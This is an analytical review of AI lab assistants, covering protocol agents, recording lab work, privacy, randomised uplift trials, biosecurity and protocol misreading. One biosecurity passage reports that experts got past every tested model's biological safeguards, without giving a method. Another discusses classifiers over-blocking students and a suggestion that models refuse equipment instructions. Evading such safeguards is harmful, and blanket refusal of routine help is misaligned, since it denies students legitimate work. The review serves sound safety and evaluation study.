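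Skowronek and colleagues try to preserve it by turning demonstrations into protocols. A researcher films herself doing the procedure and explains it aloud. The Protocol agent then combines the video, her speech and background knowledge about proteomics into a formatted protocol within minutes. The team based the protocols on recordings because they had found that AI sometimes invented details when it wrote from general knowledge.

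They tested the agent on ten procedures, ranging from simple pipetting to operating a mass spectrometer. Human raters compared the agent's protocols with the laboratory's established ones and gave the agent's an average of 4.1 out of 5 for completeness, technical accuracy, logical flow, safety instructions and formatting. This is promising for a first draft, but the average combines criteria of very different importance, so a protocol with excellent formatting and one wrong volume could still score well. The test also didn't check whether somebody new could use the protocol to make the procedure work, which matters most for tacit knowledge.

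The researcher also has to know what to explain. The New York Times (2026) quotes Jonathan Livny, a scientist at the Broad Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as saying that very good experimenters sometimes don't know why they are good. Transfyr, a Cambridge start-up, tries to address this problem by recording nearly everything. In its laboratory, most scientists wear small cameras on headbands and quietly narrate their work into microphones, while three more cameras point down at each workstation. The company also collects sensor logs from the equipment and tracks supplies down to the lot numbers of glove boxes. Its software identifies objects, hands and actions, and writes a description of every few seconds of video.

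Transfyr recently hosted technicians from Livny's laboratory to watch them extract RNA from cells. One of them, Charlie Low, has a reputation for getting experiments to work. The protocol called for a 90-second reaction, but without realizing it, she ran hers for 120 seconds because she started her timer after the reaction had begun. According to the newspaper, the extra time improved the experiment.

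So a departure from the protocol isn't always a mistake. A system that compared Low with the written instructions would have been right to flag the extra 30 seconds, but her results would probably have been worse if she had followed its correction. The recall that Skowronek and colleagues measured has the same limitation, because it shows how often their agent noticed a departure, not whether the departure would have done any harm. A better record would note that the reaction ran for 120 seconds and, separately, how it turned out. A single run by a skilled technician isn't enough to justify changing the protocol, but an experienced scientist could use that record to plan a test, dividing one batch of cells between 90 and 120 seconds and changing the protocol if the longer reaction gave better results.

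Recording so many details also makes false discoveries more likely. If Transfyr recorded 200 features of each experiment and none of them affected the result, about ten would still appear to matter by chance at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The company would need to test each apparent discovery in new experiments, as one would with Low's reaction time.

Brian Nosek, an expert on replication at the University of Virginia, likes the idea of recording everything first and working out later what matters. But he told The New York Times that Transfyr would need detailed results to prove that its system improves science. He suggested taking 50 laboratories, tracking half of the experiments and comparing their progress with that of the other half. If every laboratory ran both tracked and untracked experiments, differences in staff and equipment between laboratories would affect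 the comparison much less.

The test should track a random selection of experiments, because scientists might otherwise choose the easy ones. People may also work more carefully on camera, which would exaggerate the benefit of the system's analysis. They may apply what they learn from tracked experiments to untracked ones, which would hide some of that benefit. Transfyr's early findings are of a different kind, such as that a protocol takes one researcher six hours and another eight. This is useful to a manager but doesn't show that the system improved anyone's science.

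Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University who has studied tacit knowledge for more than 50 years, was optimistic about Transfyr's work in molecular biology, where researchers have settled many of the basic questions. He doubted it would reveal much in fields where scientists disagree about far more, including which experiments are worth doing. This seems right, because looking for the cause of success requires agreement on what success is. In 1993 Frances Rauscher and her colleagues reported that listening to Mozart briefly improved people's reasoning. When others failed to find the effect, she replied that they weren't good enough at running the experiments, and it took years to become clear that there was little evidence for the effect. Video could have shown how the experiments differed, but the two sides would still have disagreed about which differences mattered.

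### Who can see the footage?

The drawback of continuous recording is that the camera captures a scientist's mistakes as well as her technique, along with the colleagues who walk past, the labels on their samples and whatever is on the nearest screen. Low's extra 30 seconds turned out well and made a good newspaper story, but the same footage could have gone to a manager deciding whose contract to renew.

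The people building these systems have published little about how they handle privacy. SynBioBeta's *Transfyr Launches Physical AI Platform for Science with $25M Seed Funding* lists what the platform records, including the operator's actions, the surroundings, and data from equipment and the supply chain. It doesn't mention who may watch the recordings, how long the company keeps them, or how staff give or refuse consent. Hou's interviews did not focus on privacy, and it came up only in passing. It would matter for several of the designs. A monitor that warns colleagues about an earlier mistake could easily leave out the name of whoever made it, but one that tracks a scientist's heart rate has to collect data about her health.

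Where footage is processed affects who could gain access to it. Skowronek's system uses Gemini through Google Cloud, so an outside company handles the footage. LabOS can use a server in the laboratory, which keeps the video in the building but requires someone to maintain the computer. Transfyr installs its sensors at customers' sites, and its job advertisement *Field Applications Engineer* says the role may grow to include "customer-specific edge inference infrastructure", which means running models on or near the customer's premises. This would improve confidentiality, but the advertisement presents it only as a possibility.

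Companies and academic groups also have to protect unpublished work, so they need to know whether their footage helps to train somebody else's model. Transfyr's *Member of the Technical Team* (2026), another job advertisement, describes the company as building the world's largest commercial dataset on real scientific work. According to SynBioBeta, the basic training data comes from Transfyr's own laboratory, and the platform then learns each customer's context. This leaves open whether anything learned from one customer can benefit another. Customers should settle that in the contract before any filming, because it is very difficult to remove the influence of particular videos from a trained model.

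The law varies by country. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, footage of an identifiable employee is personal data. The employer needs a lawful reason to record it, must tell staff what it collects and why, and may keep the footage only as long as that purpose requires. Consent is usually a weak basis for recording at work, since European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. In Germany, a works council, elected to represent employees, also has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor them. Massachusetts, where Transfyr is based, prohibits secretly recording conversations, so visitors who talk near a scientist narrating her work need to know about the microphone.

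Limits on storage conflict with Transfyr's approach. The company wants to be able to review every second of the work because nobody knows in advance which detail will matter, and that is also a reason to keep everything indefinitely. A laboratory could compromise by pointing cameras down at the bench, so that they record mostly hands, and by deleting the video after a few months while keeping a time-stamped log of the steps. Such a log would have recorded how long Low's reaction ran, but probably not how hard she shook the tube.

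## Does it help a non-expert complete laboratory work?

Non-experts lack the training to judge laboratory guidance, so they often miss bad answers that a trained scientist could recognise, but they also have much more to gain from good ones. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with access to an AI system than without it. The best evidence on uplift in laboratory work is one large randomised trial of chatbots from mid-2025. Access to AI did not clearly increase the number of novices who finished the whole job, though it probably helped modestly with parts of it. There is much less evidence about live video and smart glasses.

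### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so many already knew some biology. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

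The trial had five tasks. Three of them, cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, made up the core sequence, which models making a virus from a known genetic sequence. (The virus in the trial was harmless.) The other two were micropipetting, which is the accurate measurement of very small volumes, and RNA quantification.

The conditions were harder than those most students face. Participants knew the goal of each task but received no protocol or technical instruction, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Hong and colleagues designed the trial this way to imitate someone learning laboratory skills alone. A student in an ordinary laboratory has a protocol and usually someone to ask, and the trial does not show whether AI would help that student more or less. The protocol might reduce the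 benefit of AI because it would already contain much of what the AI group had to get from a chatbot, or increase it by giving the chatbot something specific to work from.

People in the AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At the start these included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. The internet group had search engines, scientific papers, online textbooks and YouTube, but firewalls blocked AI tools. So the trial measured what AI adds to a large amount of free material, including video demonstrations. It doesn't show how AI compares with no help. Before randomisation, everyone took a four-hour course on using language models, including their image features.

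The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the team registered its main outcome in advance. These precautions add some credibility in a field where developers often evaluate their own systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, was one of the trial's funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

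### Few novices finished, with or without AI

Only 4 of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

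The table compares the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the size of the trial with the rates they observed.

| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Observed, internet only | Observed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | – | – | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
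| RNA quantification | – | – | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The low success rates left the trial with little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. The team had planned for a 90% chance of detecting the difference it assumed. After the trial, it calculated that with so few successes in the internet group, the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing was only 36%. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Tripling the odds would have raised it to about 17%, and the chance of detecting that was 73%. Even if AI had nearly doubled the number of people who finished, the trial would probably have missed the effect.

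The main result also depended on very few people. In the AI group, 14 participants succeeded at virus production, but only four of them also completed the other two core tasks. In the internet group, nine succeeded at virus production and five of those completed all three tasks. If two more of the AI group's 14 had completed the remaining tasks, the main result would have favoured AI. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, similarly notes that one or two lucky participants could change the outcome.

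Cell culture gave the most encouraging result. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. Chance alone would give AI a lead at least this large about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The test was one-sided, so it tested only for a benefit from AI, and a two-sided test would give a P value of roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% to 62.5%, and statistically significant (P = 0.025).

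That second figure is easy to overrate because Hong and colleagues compared the groups on four individual tasks besides the warm-up and didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. If the four results were independent and AI had no effect, there would be about a 19% chance ($1 - 0.95^4$) of at least one p-value below 5%. But the AI group also did better on time and number of attempts. They succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and those who succeeded needed a median of three attempts instead of four. For micropipetting, the median was five attempts instead of eight. It seems more likely than not that AI helped with cell culture, though a trial would need roughly 200 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of that size.

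Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which lets the result for one task inform the estimate for another and accounts for differences in skill between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. If 20% of novices could complete a new task without AI, the best estimate is that about 28% could complete it with AI, but anything from 15% to 52% would be plausible.

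This estimate is the most useful number from the trial, but it is weaker evidence than the main result. The team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the estimate assumes that the new task resembles the five in the trial. The interval also includes the possibility that AI makes novices perform somewhat worse.

### More people got partway

Completion rates don't distinguish someone who fails at the last step from someone who never starts. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, apparently because it counts the steps differently.) A statistical model of how far people progressed put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the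 task.

The result of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the steps are not separate tests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few people who start well can put their group ahead throughout the task. Some early steps are also poor measures of skill. In three of the tasks, one step only required participants to request materials, even if they were the wrong ones. The AI group made its first requests for cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but it requested the correct ones at a similar rate, partly because the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents.

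Still, help with getting started has some value. A newcomer who doesn't know what to look up can lose days before starting any lab work, and a chatbot is good at turning a vague goal into a list of tasks. This may be less useful in a normal laboratory, where the protocol and a colleague usually provide that list, and would be most useful to someone working without either.

### Did photographs help?

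Everyone in the AI group could photograph a dish or an instrument and ask a model about it, and 60% did so at least once. That figure covers only ChatGPT and Gemini because the researchers couldn't export files from Claude, so the true share may be higher. Many people used the models mainly as text chatbots, even after a course that had shown them the image features.

People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. Each additional standard deviation in the number of images was associated with 0.95 times the odds of success (confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52). Photographs may still have helped, because participants decided when to take them, and those whose cells were dying had more reason to do so. If struggling participants took most of the photographs, their lower chance of success could have hidden any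 benefit.

The same problem affects the result for overall use. Some participants barely used the models, while others used 1.4 million tokens (word fragments). Heavier users had 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture, but the interval, 0.71 to 2.73, is too wide to support much of a conclusion. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more clearly related to success. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.91 times the odds, about the same as having AI (roughly 1.8 times).

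In exit surveys, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The AI group ranked it above every individual model, but they could split their votes between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they used language models more often than any single website. The ranking therefore doesn't mean that they found YouTube more helpful than AI as a whole, though it does suggest that chatbots had not replaced demonstrations. Hong and colleagues suspect that people learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like more easily by watching than by reading, which seems right. If so, one of the best things smart glasses could offer a novice is a short video of someone doing the next step, which the system could show without understanding what the camera sees.

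Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more confident that the models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI group's disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to difficult work. Yet the AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Its members could see each wrong answer they received but not how they would have done without the models. Although their falling confidence is good evidence that the models often gave unhelpful answers, it is therefore poor evidence that the models were no help overall.

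### Why test scores overstated the benefit

The result surprised many experts. In a separate survey, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. They were optimistic partly because language models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best systems scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about failed experiments, where the experts scored 44%. The image-based questions imitated what a novice at the bench might ask, such as how to read a piece of test equipment or whether a dish is contaminated. Models first outscored experts on these in mid-2025, the same summer as the trial. The report also describes an institute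 study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol compared with people using the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that odds ratio would mean about 54% of the AI group did.

But all of these tests end with words on a page. At the bench, the novice first has to notice that something is wrong, then describe or photograph it well enough, get a correct answer and carry it out. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly, while the novice notices 60% of problems, presents 80% of those adequately and follows 80% of the correct answers properly. The share of problems that get fixed is

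$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.85 \times 0.8 \approx 0.33$$

or about a third. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a better model may not help much. Even a model that never gave a wrong answer would raise the share only to 38%. A camera system that noticed nine problems in ten would raise it to 49%, without any improvement in the answers. This is the best argument for live video with novices, and it depends on the system being able to find mistakes reliably.

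Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations for the gap between test scores and bench results. The first is that test questions usually come from experts, who write in precise technical language, whereas novices don't know the right terms and may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The second is that the participants hadn't learned to use the models well and might have done better with more training. Both could be true. The gap should shrink as people become more used to AI if the second is right, but some of it will remain as long as the users are novices if the first is right.

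Among the separate tasks in the trial, cell culture showed the largest gain from AI, with success rising by nearly 14 percentage points, while AI made no visible difference to success at molecular cloning. The planners had assumed a gain of 27 points for cloning, which depends heavily on working out the right design and materials, and only 5 for cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. The results complicate the usual view that AI supplies knowledge but can't teach hand skills. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but cloning required specific details that they often got wrong. The UK AI Security Institute had also found that models struggled to complete DNA designs of this sort from start to finish. Whether a task needs skilled hands may therefore matter less than whether a generally sound answer is good enough. If so, AI should be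 fairly useful for routine procedures with a written protocol, as long as the details come from the protocol and not from the model.

The institute also mentions its own wet-lab studies, in which novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no success rates, participant numbers or results for a group without AI, so it is unclear whether these findings are more positive than those of the Active Site trial. In that trial, novices without AI also succeeded at some hard tasks, and more than half of them managed cell culture. The link between heavier use and success may also have the same weakness as the results on photographs, because a person whose experiment is going well has more steps left to ask about.

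### A small trial at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos pilot, which Romero-Severson and colleagues published in December 2025, looks more favourable to AI at first. Ten Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience had three days to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five used the internet alone, and five also had o1, a text-based reasoning model from OpenAI. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 finished all three days, compared with one of the five without it.

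A success rate of 60% against 20% would be impressive in a large trial. With ten people, it is entirely compatible with chance. Suppose that AI made no difference and that the same four people would have finished in either group. The number of ways to choose which four of the ten are successful is 210. In 50 of these, three of the four are in the AI group, and in 5, all four are. The probability that chance alone puts at least three of them in the AI group is therefore

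$$\frac{50 + 5}{210} \approx 0.26$$

Counting equally uneven splits favouring the internet group doubles this probability to about 0.52, so about half of all such trials of a useless assistant would show a gap this large in one direction or the other. The researchers say the pilot was too small for statistical significance. They would have needed nearly 30 people in each group to reliably detect a true difference between 20% and 60%.

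Participants who failed could try again. After these retries, one more person in the AI group had finished, making four of five, and two more in the internet group, making three of five. The internet group's figures come from the individual results, because the paper's text is inconsistent. It reports only one more success in that group, which would make two of five, but gives the total as three. Mass spectrometry showed that one person in each group had completed all the steps without the bacteria producing a detectable amount of the protein, so the confirmed successes were three of five with AI and two of five without. By either count, the groups differed by one person.

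The comparison is harder to interpret because an expert could help volunteers who got stuck, including by helping them write another prompt to the model. This was sensible for a pilot intended partly to learn where people run into trouble. But some of the AI group's success may be due to the expert's help, and people in both groups might have done worse alone.

The pilot provides even less evidence about cameras and voice, because the AI group typed its questions. The team had expected untrained people to prefer the live video and audio version of ChatGPT, which it tried first. Some volunteers complained that it interrupted them with questions too often, some disliked its voice, and some had trouble positioning the camera to show their work. ChatGPT also described equipment details that did not exist, including a red button. The team reports that these problems seemed to go away with o1.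 But it had changed the model and the interface at the same time, so the improvement could have come from better reasoning, the return to text, or both. Romero-Severson and colleagues still expect vision and voice to be essential to a useful laboratory assistant.

### LabOS and its junior scientists

According to Scientific American, junior scientists who had trained for one week with LabOS, which uses smart glasses, got results virtually indistinguishable from those of experts in a procedure that increases the amount of a protein in cells. Le Cong, the Stanford bioengineer who co-leads the project, told the magazine, "I couldn't tell the difference as a professor."

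In the preprint by Cong and colleagues, LabOS first recorded experts doing the work, then guided junior scientists through it on the glasses. The team concluded from the level of the protein in the cells that the junior scientists "successfully achieved over 80% efficiency". This laboratory outcome is better evidence than a questionnaire or a score on a set of videos. It shows that at least some people can do good work while using the system.

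But most of the evidence needed to judge LabOS's contribution is missing. Cong and colleagues don't report how many junior scientists took part, how many attempts they made, or what efficiency the experts achieved. There was no comparison group that spent a week learning the same procedure from a written protocol and a colleague. Such a group might also have exceeded 80%, since a week is a fair amount of time to practise one procedure. Neither account mentions blinding, so the person comparing the results may have known who had produced them. "Junior scientist" is also vague. It could mean a new doctoral student who already handles cells every day and is much less of a novice than most participants in the Active Site trial.

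If three junior scientists used the glasses and all three succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 29% to 100%, even without any of the other problems. A stronger test would randomly assign 60 newcomers to a week with LabOS or a week with a colleague, and have someone who doesn't know which group each newcomer was in measure the cells. It should also record the colleague's hours. The glasses would still be useful if they only matched ordinary teaching but saved an experienced scientist several days.

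Kourosh Darvish, a University of Toronto researcher who was not involved in LabOS, called the work promising but told Scientific American that the field needs shared standards and validation. The rest of the evidence supports him, because no published trial isolates the effect of vision or voice on a novice's work. In the Active Site trial, everyone in the AI group could upload images, so the results can't separate the value of photographs from that of text. The Los Alamos trial used only text, and the LabOS demonstration combined the camera, the display, the recordings of experts and a week of practice.

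To separate these effects, researchers could give participants the same protocol and underlying model, and randomly assign them to use text, text with photographs, or live video with voice. A fourth group with only the protocol would show whether any version helps. The trial would need to be large, because the difference between two versions is probably smaller than the difference between having an assistant and having none. If the difference between versions were no larger than the gap in cell culture, four groups would require about 800 people. A cheaper design could use short routine procedures that take an afternoon rather than a summer, and measure errors as well as final success.

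Newer models make this more urgent. As of October 2026, no public wet-lab trial appears to have tested novices with a model released this year. The Active Site participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and models have since improved considerably, including at reading images, so 1.42 does not measure the benefit of a current system. Better answers should increase that benefit, especially for tasks like cloning where wrong details held people back, but the other obstacles between an answer and a finished experiment remain.

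### Help for students and for malicious novices

The Active Site and Los Alamos researchers mainly wanted to know whether AI could help an untrained person misuse biology, rather than how well it teaches. Biological work is dual-use, meaning the same skills can serve harmless and harmful ends. An assistant that helps a student keep cells alive or recover from a failed experiment could give the same help to someone with bad intentions, and it can't easily tell from a question about a centrifuge which of them is asking.

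These results have different implications for teaching and for security. A student deciding whether to use an assistant cares mainly about the likely benefit, and a 1.4-fold improvement at little cost is attractive even if it is uncertain. People responsible for biosecurity must worry more about the upper end of the range, because a few successes could do great harm. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Models have since improved, and a determined person might have more time, better tools and more skill with AI. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a malicious novice would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

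Developers respond to this risk by restricting some biological assistance. According to the UK AI Security Institute, they train models to refuse harmful requests, use additional systems to monitor conversations and block dangerous answers, and may ban users who seem malicious. These measures have become harder to defeat. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to get around one model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. However, the experts got around the safeguards in every system they tested. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are even harder to protect because users can remove the safeguards.

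Safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous exchanges, can also get in the way of legitimate work. The models in the Active Site trial ran without them, so a student using an ordinary account might get less help than the trial's participants did if a filter mistook an innocent question for a dangerous one. Hong and colleagues did not measure how often that would happen.

Romero-Severson and colleagues saw how much the AI's invented details about equipment confused their volunteers, and suggest that models might therefore refuse to give specific instructions for operating common biological equipment. This could slow down a malicious novice, but it would also take help away from new students, who all have to learn to use the same equipment. Restrictions on particular dangerous organisms and procedures would affect students much less, because hardly any beginner needs help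 with them. The institute similarly observes that, in general, a category of misuse is easier to defend against when it has few harmless applications. This favours helping people with routine procedures, such as using a centrifuge, and refusing when the purpose or the material is dangerous, even though some malicious users will benefit from the routine help.

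## How are written protocols and spoken words misread?

A number in a protocol usually passes through several stages before a beginner acts on it. Somebody typed it, perhaps years ago, and software turned the page into text. The beginner then asked about it aloud in her own words, and the model picked out the relevant step. A mistake at any stage can produce a clear, confident instruction with the wrong number, so she can't tell from the answer which stage failed. The stage matters because a remedy for one kind of mistake often doesn't fix another.

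| Where the error enters | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The written protocol | "Dilute 1:10", with no volumes | A sample about 10% too strong or too weak |
| Reading the page | "µL" becomes "mL" | A thousand times too much liquid |
| A gap in the protocol | The model assumes a common rotor size | A force 20% too low |
| Keeping track of the steps | The model counts two washes as three | An unwanted chemical left in the sample |
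| Speech recognition | "Fifteen" becomes "fifty" | More than three times the volume |
| The user's description | "The buffer", when two are on the bench | Good advice about the wrong bottle |

### Unclear and outdated protocols

A "1:10 dilution" can mean one part of sample in ten parts altogether, or one part of sample plus ten parts of liquid. With 1 mL of sample, the first reading calls for 9 mL of liquid and the second for 10 mL, so the sample makes up a different share of the mixture:

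$$\frac{1}{1+9} = 10\% \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1}{1+10} \approx 9.1\%$$

This rarely matters for a single dilution, but biologists often dilute a sample repeatedly, for example to get few enough bacteria on a plate to count, and the error compounds. Six dilutions of one part in ten make a sample a million times weaker, while six of one part added to ten make it $11^6$, or about 1.77 million, times weaker. Someone who mixes the second way but calculates the first way will underestimate the number of bacteria by 44%.

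The size of the error also depends on the ratio. At 1:1,000 the two readings give practically the same concentration, but a 1:2 dilution leaves either half or a third of the original concentration. A model can't avoid the problem by learning one convention, because "1:1" almost always means equal volumes, even in laboratories where "1:10" means one part in ten.

Ordinary words can also be misread. "Repeat the wash twice" could mean two washes in total or three. If each wash removes 90% of an unwanted chemical, two washes leave 1% of it and three leave 0.1%.

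A protocol can also be clear but out of date. Suppose a protocol calls for 2 µL of buffer in a 20 µL reaction, and the buffer is sold at ten times its working strength. If the supplier switches to a version sold at five times working strength, the same 2 µL gives half the intended strength, and an assistant that follows the protocol will repeat the mistake every time.

Scientists also change published protocols as they use them. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests AI models on such changes with 149 tasks from 96 protocols. A laboratory may note a change only in a margin, or not write it down at all, so an assistant that has only the published version could guide a newcomer through a procedure the laboratory no longer uses. Other protocols contain mistakes from the start. For *LabCompiler* (2026), experts marked the errors in protocols that teams had written for iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition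 mainly for students.

### Lost symbols and wrong units

The Greek letter in "µL" is easy to lose. In some older documents, a printed µ is stored as an ordinary "m" in a special font, so copying the text can turn 5 µL into 5 mL, a thousandfold error, without any warning. Sometimes the mistake is obvious because 5 mL won't fit in a 1.5 mL tube. But 1 mL does fit, and a beginner told to add 1 mL of an enzyme instead of 1 µL might only become suspicious when she finds that the whole vial holds 50 µL. The opposite error is harder to notice. If the assistant gives 1 µL where the protocol calls for 1 mL, the liquid fits in any tube, and the reaction ends up with almost none of that ingredient.

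Superscript formatting can be lost in the same way. If software converts "2 × 10⁵ cells" to "2 × 105 cells", a reader who takes it literally will start with 210 cells instead of 200,000.

Centrifuges cause trouble because protocols often give a force and the panel a speed. The relative centrifugal force (RCF), as a multiple of gravity, is

$$\text{RCF} = 1.118 \times 10^{-5} \times r \times N^2$$

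where $r$ is the distance from the centre of the rotor in centimetres and $N$ is the speed in revolutions per minute (rpm). At 3,000 rpm and 8 cm, this gives

$$1.118 \times 10^{-5} \times 8 \times 3{,}000^2 \approx 805$$

If the protocol calls for 3,000 × g and the user enters 3,000 rpm, her sample gets about a quarter of the intended force. The correct speed would be about 5,790 rpm. Some of the cells may stay in the liquid, and she may pour them away in the next step. The opposite mistake, entering 3,000 × g where the protocol meant 3,000 rpm, applies 3.7 times the intended force, and both settings look normal on the panel.

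Models now seem fairly good at reading a table if they are given it directly. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on tables and figures from biology papers. Accuracy was highest when the models were given an image of the table or figure alone, lower when they were given the whole paper, and lowest when they had to find the paper themselves. The same probably applies to protocols, so a beginner would do better to photograph the relevant table than to upload a long manual, and either would be better than asking a model to look the protocol up. Her photograph may be worse than the images in the test, though, especially if the sheet is creased or stained.

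### Gaps, guesses and lost places

When a protocol leaves something out, a language model tends to fill in what is typical, because it learned from many other protocols. This is often helpful. Most enzymes that cut DNA work well at 37 °C, so 37 °C is a sensible guess if the protocol gives no temperature. But SmaI, a common DNA-cutting enzyme, works best at 25 °C. A trained scientist might recognise 37 °C as a guess, while a beginner would probably assume it came from the protocol.

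Some guesses do much more harm than others. If an assistant uses the right formula to convert 3,000 × g to rpm but assumes a radius of 10 cm because it can't see the rotor, it will recommend about 5,180 rpm, which produces 2,400 × g in an 8 cm rotor. That is 20% too low, a much less serious error than confusing force with speed. The assistant should still state the radius it assumed so that someone can correct it.

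Small errors matter much more in DNA sequences. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. The trial's cloning task asked participants to choose among 17 DNA fragments to build two plasmids (small circular pieces of DNA). Success required both plasmids to match the reference exactly, apart from a few permitted variants. An easier milestone required just one plasmid with no more than ten mutations. The AI group reached the milestone slightly more often (28.6% to 23.7%) but fully succeeded slightly less often. These differences could easily be due to chance, though they would fit with models that help people get close to the right design but get details wrong.

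Laurent and colleagues likewise describe models' handling of exact inputs as "fragile". The sequences in their cloning tasks often had 3,000 letters or more. If a model copied each letter correctly 99.9% of the time, and errors were independent, the chance of a perfect copy would be

$$0.999^{3{,}000} \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. Access to tools, probably the ability to write and run code, improved the results substantially. An ordinary program copies text without errors and converts units the same way every time, so an assistant should leave both jobs to such a program and use the language model to work out what the user wants.

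Models also lose their place in long procedures, partly because they have trouble matching video to steps, but it can happen with text alone. *From Prompts to Protocols* tested, in simulation, an agent that writes protocols for automated laboratories. Given the same request 35 times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a correct protocol 33 times. In one of the two failures, the plan called for mixing colours without first fetching a beaker.

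A person at a bench is much less likely to notice a missing chemical step than a missing beaker. One of the artificial errors in *LabCompiler* deletes the step that stops a labelling reaction before the cells are washed. Each remaining line looks reasonable on its own, so a reader can find the error only by working out what state the cells must be in before the wash. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks biological protocols one step at a time, has a separate category for such errors, where a step depends on something the earlier steps did not provide.

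### How well do models find errors in protocols?

Several tests ask a model to find an error planted in a protocol. The best known was ProtocolQA, which offered multiple-choice answers. Its successor, ProtocolQA2, is part of LABBench2 and has 125 tasks without answer choices. Experts changed a detail, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. They then described the failed result and asked the model for the cause. Laurent and colleagues also told the models to name only one error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several possible changes. A beginner who doesn't know to ask for a single error may get several possible causes without knowing which to check first.

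Every model scored lower on LABBench2 than on the older benchmark, by 26 to 46 percentage points across the kinds of task the two share. The new tasks are harder, partly because the model has to produce the answer instead of choosing it from a list. That makes the new scores the better guide to bench work, where nobody supplies a set of possible answers.

ProtocolQA2 still gives the model a large hint by revealing that the experiment failed. An assistant would be more useful if it found the error before the user started. *BioPRM* is closer to this, because the model gets a complete protocol and must judge whether a particular step is correct. Its instructions are to choose "correct" unless it has a sufficient basis for reporting an error. This caution is sensible. If a checker wrongly flagged 5% of correct steps, and these false alarms were independent, a correct 20-step protocol would have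 a 64% chance of at least one ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). A beginner has no good way to dismiss a false alarm and might change a step that was right.

*LabCompiler* sets an even harder task, in which the model must repair a faulty protocol without changing the rest of the information. A model that fixes an incubation time but rounds a volume two steps later without flagging the change has replaced one error with another that the user has less reason to look for.

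The most recent scores come from chemistry and materials science. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) gave eight multimodal models 756 questions that combined laboratory evidence with the procedure so far and asked for an open-ended judgement. The models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%. Each question had its own marking scheme, so a score of 45.8% doesn't mean that the best model was right 46% of the time.

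The low LabOPBench scores don't necessarily contradict the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best models beat experts on questions about failed experiments, because the two tests used different subjects, questions and marking schemes. The LabOPBench questions are about what to do as an experiment changes, which is much harder than reading a volume from step 4 of a protocol. A current model would probably do far better on a routine protocol. But the low scores are a good reason not to assume that a model that reads a protocol well can also decide what to do once the work has departed from it.

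### Misheard words and wrong descriptions

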